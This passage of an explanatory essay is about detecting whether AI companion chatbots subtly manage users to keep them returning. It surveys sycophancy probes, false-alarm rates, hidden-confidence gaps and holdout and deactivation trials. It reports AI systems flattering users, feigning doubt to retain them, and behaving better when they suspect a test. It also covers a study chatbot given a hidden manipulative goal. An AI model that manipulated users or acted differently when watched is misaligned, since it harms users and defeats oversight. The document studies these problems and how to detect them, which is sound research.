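When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's use of follow-up questions with users in this state fell by about 8 points a week, or roughly 25 points in total. Instead, it increasingly set limits or referred people to outside help, but it challenged them hardly any more often. The mix of user states stayed about the same from week to week, so the change was not just a result of people becoming less distressed, although what they disclosed may have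 changed in ways the categories missed.

A test that sends each model one message would have missed this drift. The drift is also poor evidence for the hypothesis about Ruth, because a system trying to keep its users would be unlikely to send more of them elsewhere.

Comparisons between users gave more suggestive results. When people asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave those who felt closely bonded to the chatbot 10 points more warmth and 19 points less advice. It asked people at high psychological risk 27 points fewer questions when they were upset about an event. Replika did nearly the opposite, asking high-risk users more questions about distress that came from within and agreeing with their beliefs less. Chu and colleagues treat all of these results as exploratory because some groups were very small. The model that sorted the replies also missed about two thirds of those that set limits, pushed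 back or referred someone to help.

The larger difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If a chatbot is warmer to attached users, training may have rewarded it for keeping them, for comforting them, or for matching the tone of the conversation. The researchers say their method shows how a system responds but not why, and can't recover what the company trained for. None of their five states concerned leaving. An auditor could add states such as "back after several days away" or "replies getting shorter" and use the same method to see which of the chatbot's replies become more frequent. Showing that those signs were the cause would require an experiment that changed them deliberately.

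### Looking for sycophancy inside the model

Developers can also look at a model's activations. Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer by adding a list of numbers, which researchers call a direction. A similar direction can serve as a detector if a program scores how far the activations point along it.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors, working with Anthropic, described an automatic way to find directions for character traits, which they called persona vectors. To find the direction for sycophancy, they asked a model the same questions after instructing it to be sycophantic and after instructing it not to be, then took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. The score along this direction just before the model replied helped predict how sycophantic the reply would be. The score distinguished well between very different instructions, but worked less well for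 small differences under similar instructions, the kind of difference a test for Ruth's assistant would have to find.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy of such detectors in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. In their examples, a professor states a belief, such as that the city of Bishkek is in Germany, and asks what the assistant believes. When the belief is false, a sycophantic reply agrees with it and a candid reply gives the truth. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random sycophantic reply a higher score than a random candid one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

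The best detector scored 0.976 on the subjects it had learned from and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was new to it. Bajwa and Poesio warn that it may partly have detected agreement of any kind, honest or not. Their figures allow a rough check. In 29% of the candid training examples the professor was right and the assistant agreed honestly. If the test examples had the same mix, a detector that recognised only agreement would be right about the other 71% and would have to guess about the 29%, for a score of

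0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855

On familiar subjects, the detector's score of 0.976 is well above what it could get by detecting agreement alone, so it must have learned something about sycophancy itself. On arithmetic, its score of 0.879 is barely above that level. A developer who relied on such a detector might therefore flag an assistant every time it rightly told Ruth that her new ending worked.

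Detectors need to work on unfamiliar material, because no one will have training examples of Ruth's evenings. In the same study, a detector for high-stakes situations scored 0.993 on examples like its training data, but only 0.774 on real conversations. Larger models may be easier to read. On a set of role-played lies, Bajwa and Poesio reached 0.706 with the small model, while Apollo Research had reached 0.964 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

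### What false alarms do

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the 2025 Apollo study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors, the researchers set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. Suppose a detector for AI systems managing users did as well, and one conversation in 1,000 contained this behaviour. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 97 of the 100 real cases but also flag about 1,000 conversations without it, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

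This would make it a bad basis for accusing a chatbot over any single conversation. It matters less in a comparison between groups. If a detector catches a share *t* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

difference in flags = (*t* − *f*) × difference in real cases

A mediocre detector might catch 60% of real cases and wrongly flag 10% of other replies. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of replies to settled users and 30% of replies to users about to leave, the detector flags 15% and 25% of them respectively. The measured difference is half the real one, but these errors would not produce a difference if the real rates were equal.

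A detector can show a difference between groups where none exists if its false-alarm rate, *f*, depends on the user's state. For example, a detector that reacts to emotional language will raise more false alarms with unhappy users, who are also more likely to leave. The tester can check for this by running the detector on replies to both groups, using only replies that people have judged honest, and comparing the false-alarm rates. Language models that grade replies for warmth or flattery need the same check.

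### Hidden confidence and written reasoning

Activations might also reveal feigned doubt. Saurav Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models often have a fair idea of whether their answers are right. They asked models whether one of their own answers was true, and read off the probability that the model gave to the word "true". With a suitable format, this matched how often the answers were right reasonably well. A tester could compare that internal figure with what the model tells the user:

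gap = internal confidence − stated confidence

A model whose stated confidence was 20 points below its internal probability with every user would be poorly calibrated. If the gap appeared only with users who tend to come back when the model expresses doubt, it would be much stronger evidence of feigned doubt than hesitant wording alone. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4's internal probabilities less accurate, but this matters less here because the test compares two groups of users, and any inaccuracy should be the same for both. Outsiders who can't see the probabilities can approximate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives each answer.

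Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply. A line such as "she seems about to leave, so I should sound less certain" would be strong evidence if it appeared repeatedly, especially if deleting it changed the reply. Its absence would show little, because the written reasoning can omit a habit that shapes the reply, or include a kinder reason for it, as happened with Williams and colleagues' model. Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), an account of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

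There may be no hidden motive to find. Training could teach an assistant to be warmer when a user's messages get shorter, without giving it any concept of keeping that user. A detector for deception or an intention to manipulate would then correctly find nothing, even though the assistant still managed Ruth. Tests that change the user's state don't have this weakness, because they check whether the assistant's behavior depends on that state, however the model produces the dependence.

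The model's internal representation of the user might be a better target. Bajwa and Poesio describe a 2024 dashboard that used such detectors to show what a chatbot had inferred about a person's age, gender, education and social position, and let the person change it. A developer could try to build a similar detector for "about to leave", add that direction to the model's activations without changing the conversation, and see whether the assistant becomes warmer or less certain. A clear change would be good evidence that expecting the user to leave affects the model's behavior, but finding no change would be weaker evidence against this, because a direction that detects something well doesn't always control it. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the methods that were best at detecting deception and high-stakes situations were not the best at steering the model.

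### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for guessing from prompt length. When they applied it to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, it classed 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. It tended to class heavily structured or formatted prompts as tests, so a chatbot test should probably use messages as untidy as those people really send.

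Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. A false description of the test's purpose shifted performance in the other direction.

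Adding a single sentence did change a newer model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls the result tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit with OpenAI's finding.

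Anthropic's own audits suggest that the problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined Claude Mythos 5.2's activations during simulated conversations and tasks. Anthropic judged that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

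Most of this evidence comes from tasks rather than chat, but it should still affect how testers write prompts. If the simulated Ruth says she is about to cancel and then asks for an opinion, a capable model may infer what is being tested. Having her send a few short replies after a four-day absence would make the purpose of the test less obvious.

Comparing two versions of a conversation also gives some protection. If both look equally like tests, a suspicious model can hide a difference by behaving well in both, but its suspicion can't easily create a difference. Finding a clear difference in how the model treats settled and departing users is therefore more informative than finding none. This doesn't hold if one version looks more artificial than the other. A developer can check for that by running both versions through a detector like the one Nguyen and colleagues built, and discarding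 pairs with very different scores.

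## How could it be detected among users?

Tests can show that a model treats departing users differently, but finding out whether this keeps them from leaving, or leaves them worse off, requires studying the users themselves. Satisfaction scores are little help, because a contented user like Ruth would give her assistant the top score.

### Better questions than "Are you satisfied?"

Researchers can measure other things, though each of them can raise a false alarm:

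| Measure | Suspicious result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use and enjoyment over time | Visits rise while enjoyment per visit falls | A deadline or a family illness |
| Regret about a past session, judged a week later | Users often wish they had spent the time differently | People also regret staying up late with a good novel |
| Willingness to pay for limits | Users would pay for a tool that closes the app at ten | They want more sleep, whatever is keeping them up |
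| Change after a break | Users choose to return less than before | They found another chatbot |
| Approval once informed | Users object when they learn how the system chooses its replies | The explanation sounded sinister |

These measures identify different people. Ruth wouldn't stand out on the first, because she enjoys her evenings as much as ever. Asking her about regret is more likely to reveal a problem if researchers pick the session at random, so that she doesn't just describe the best one. She may enjoy a conversation on Tuesday and regret it on Saturday, when she realises she could have rung her father instead. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may make people feel better about the conversation and still leave them lonelier.

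If a user pays to limit her own use, that suggests she has trouble controlling it, because otherwise she could just stop. In a 2022 study, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and many cut their use substantially. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. But people were partly unaware of these problems, so a user who wouldn't pay for a limit may still need one.

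### Holdout groups

A company can measure a feature's effect by withholding it from a randomly chosen holdout group. Most users might get an assistant like Ruth's, while the holdout group gets one that can't consult the record of past visits when it sets its tone. Because the groups are chosen at random, any clear difference between large groups after six months is probably due to the feature. If the feature increased visits but also increased regret, or reduced the time people spent with their families, the company would know that it was keeping people coming back without helping them.

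This assumes the company can switch the behavior off. If training has built the behavior into the model itself, the company needs a comparison model trained without any reward for return visits.

The differences may also be tiny. In Chen and colleagues' matchmaking simulation, the new method raised the share of players who stayed in each round only from about 52% to 52.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p₁* to *p₂*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

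*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

With *p₁* at 0.52 and *p₂* at 0.5236 (before rounding), *n* is about 300,000 people per group. The two groups together would make up less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. An outside auditor who recruited 1,000 people per group could reliably detect only a rise of about six percentage points or more.

A company records retention automatically, but it has to survey users to measure regret, and most people ignore surveys. Even if only 2% of each group replied, the company would have 6,000 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. It would have to check that the feature hadn't changed who replied, since users who are fond of an assistant may be more willing to answer its surveys.

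### Paying people to stop

Outsiders can't withhold a feature, but they can pay people to give up the whole product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The group spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

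The more relevant finding for Ruth is that people who had taken the break went on using Facebook less and valued it less. Economists often measure what a free product is worth by asking how much someone would have to pay users to give it up. If a few weeks without the product lowers that price, the original price probably overstated the benefit. A company that looked only at how unwilling its users were to leave would overstate the benefit in the same way.

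*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies compare using chatbots with abstaining from them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the Facebook experiment. The researchers assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group served as the control. Having this group abstain too made the two groups' experiences more alike and was meant to keep their dropout rates similar.

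Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but there was no clear effect on their mood or general well-being. About 42% said their social lives had improved, and about as many reported little or no change.

This doesn't mean ChatGPT had been managing anyone, because an assistant can replace conversations with other people just by being useful. About 84% of participants used it mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes. People with older accounts benefited more from the break, but the benefit didn't depend on how much time participants spent with AI each day. Daily time spent may therefore be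 a poor guide to who would benefit from a break.

The trial has weaknesses. About 26% of the control group dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers also accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who wanted more, perhaps including the most dependent. The two-week group later reported using AI less than the control group did, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference could be due to chance.

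Researchers would have to randomise twice to separate the effect of a managed tone from the effect of a useful tool. Half of the participants would use an assistant like Ruth's and half a plain one, and then half of each group would take a break. If the break helped users of the managed assistant more, that would suggest the extra benefit came from getting away from the way it treated them. Detecting an extra benefit of 0.10 standard deviations with a simple comparison would take about 12,600 people. That is expensive, but it is close to the size of the French experiment and far below the 600,000 needed to detect the small change in retention.

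### Products people wish did not exist

People can also keep using a product they would rather be without because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the other participating students at their university would also be paid to stop, the averages fell to $40 and $36.

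The researchers then asked students whether they wanted everyone taking part, including themselves, to deactivate their accounts. The average user would pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. The choices had real stakes because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two thirds of the students.

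On average, TikTok's existence was worth −$28 to its users, but they needed $59 to quit while others stayed, which implies that being without it while others had it was worth −$87 to them. The students put a large positive value on map apps when the researchers asked the same questions about those, so they did not simply dislike technology.

This trap probably matters less for Ruth, because her conversations are private and nobody excludes her if she stops. It fits competitive uses of AI better. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents what they would pay for a premium AI subscription for their teenagers. Demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers using AI. Such a tool can spread even if most of its adopters would prefer a collective ban.

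The method is worth copying in one respect, because it also includes people who don't use the product. Students without a TikTok account would have paid $67 on average for the other students to deactivate theirs. Ruth's sister might pay something for Ruth's assistant to disappear, but a survey of its users would not show that.

### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

Companies can also look for harm in past conversations. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment, in which an interaction leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves.

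The researchers used Clio, a tool that uses language models to analyse users' conversations. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe and described the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group so that the researchers could study the results without reading the conversations themselves. Compared with human raters, the first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard, because on a four-level scale "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

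The 1.5 million conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude usually validated what the user already believed, often about what another person was thinking, and rarely invented anything. In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

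A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never tell Claude.

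In Sharma and colleagues' sample of rated conversations, which ran from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase began around the time of the Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 releases, but it continued gradually for months. The data don't distinguish between two possible explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer plain mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may have dropped out of the sample, leaving a larger share of personal conversations.

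Users gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential for disempowerment. When the researchers used Anthropic's own preference model to choose among as many as 32 replies to difficult prompts, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially. Training on that model would therefore not correct the problem, and training directly on users' ratings could make it worse.

The study is good evidence that a company can monitor serious harm at scale without employees reading people's chats. Its method would probably miss Ruth's assistant, however, because it examined each conversation separately, and each of her evening chats might be rated "mild" at most. To find the pattern, Anthropic would have to link a user's conversations over months and check whether Claude's replies changed after the user stayed away.

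### Can users tell, and do warnings help?

It would be simpler if users noticed for themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether they do, along with a warning system called DISARM. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked suspect replies for this group, and they could open a label to see the wording, the tactic and the possible motive.

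People moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting when they saw no warnings, and 3.3 points when they did. Those who saw no warnings mostly trusted the chatbot, rating its intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 among those who saw them. In a pilot study, many participants spotted the manipulation unaided because it was so blatant, and the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. So although people can recognise clumsy manipulation, they can't be relied on to recognise subtler manipulation.

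Even people who saw the warnings questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed the substance of its advice about six times as often, and in around 40% of their messages they didn't resist it.

The warnings worked partly because they were nearly always right about what the chatbot was doing. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming any tactic it would use, and the interface showed this to the user. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with them at close to chance, scoring 0.01 to 0.11. The experiment therefore shows how well accurate warnings could work, but no detector yet exists that could supply them.

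It also didn't test the warnings on an honest chatbot. A notice reading "this could be manipulative" might put people off good advice just as effectively. Ruth's assistant might never write a plan or use a phrase that software could highlight, so a monthly summary would suit her better. If it showed that the assistant had taken her side in 38 of 40 conversations about her sister, she could judge whether she was right that often.

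At the end of the study, Smith and colleagues told all participants about the chatbot's hidden goal. Both groups then rated the advice lower, and on three of five measures the drop was larger among people who had seen no warnings. Their earlier approval had depended partly on not knowing what the chatbot was doing, and a test of informed approval is meant to detect that dependence.

A fair version for Ruth would need a neutral description and a comparison. Suppose researchers tell some users that the assistant sounds less sure when doing so is likely to bring them back, and 30% no longer approve of it. They tell other users something harmless that may also sound cold, such as that the assistant chooses words by calculating probabilities, and 12% no longer approve. The 18-point difference is a better estimate than the 30% of how many users object to being managed.

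### Who could run these studies?

Companies have most of the data. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* analysed over 4 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Outside researchers have to ask users for their chat histories, and most users don't share them. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' survey, only about a fifth of participants did. Following people over time is harder still. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 Character.AI users. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, including 108 who no longer used chatbots. The study corrected for dropout statistically, but no correction can fully replace the people who dropped out, who may include both those who quit happily and those who were doing worst.

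Privacy rules limit what companies can study. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study a full year. Deleting records protects users from leaks, but it makes patterns that develop over many months harder to find. An auditor could avoid some of this conflict between privacy and detection by specifying a holdout test, having the company run it, and receiving only the totals for each group.

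Asking users for consent is awkward because they may behave differently if they know what researchers are looking for. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether moods spread. It had not asked for their specific consent, and there was an outcry when the results were published two years later. Removing a suspect feature from a holdout group is easier to defend, because the company isn't exposing anyone to a new feature. The company can also ask for general permission in advance and explain the details afterwards.

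The hardest results to interpret will come from people who use an assistant heavily because it helps them. A housebound man may talk to one for four hours a day and be miserable during a break. That distress doesn't prove harmful dependence, since people with poor sight are also miserable without their glasses. Researchers could learn more from his choices. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study that could help. Participants first have AI blocked by software they can bypass, then have it fully blocked, and then return to normal use. Someone who wanted the first block but kept bypassing it would have trouble stopping. If the housebound man never wanted a block, and went back to four hours a day after the break with no regrets, researchers would have little reason to call his use a problem.
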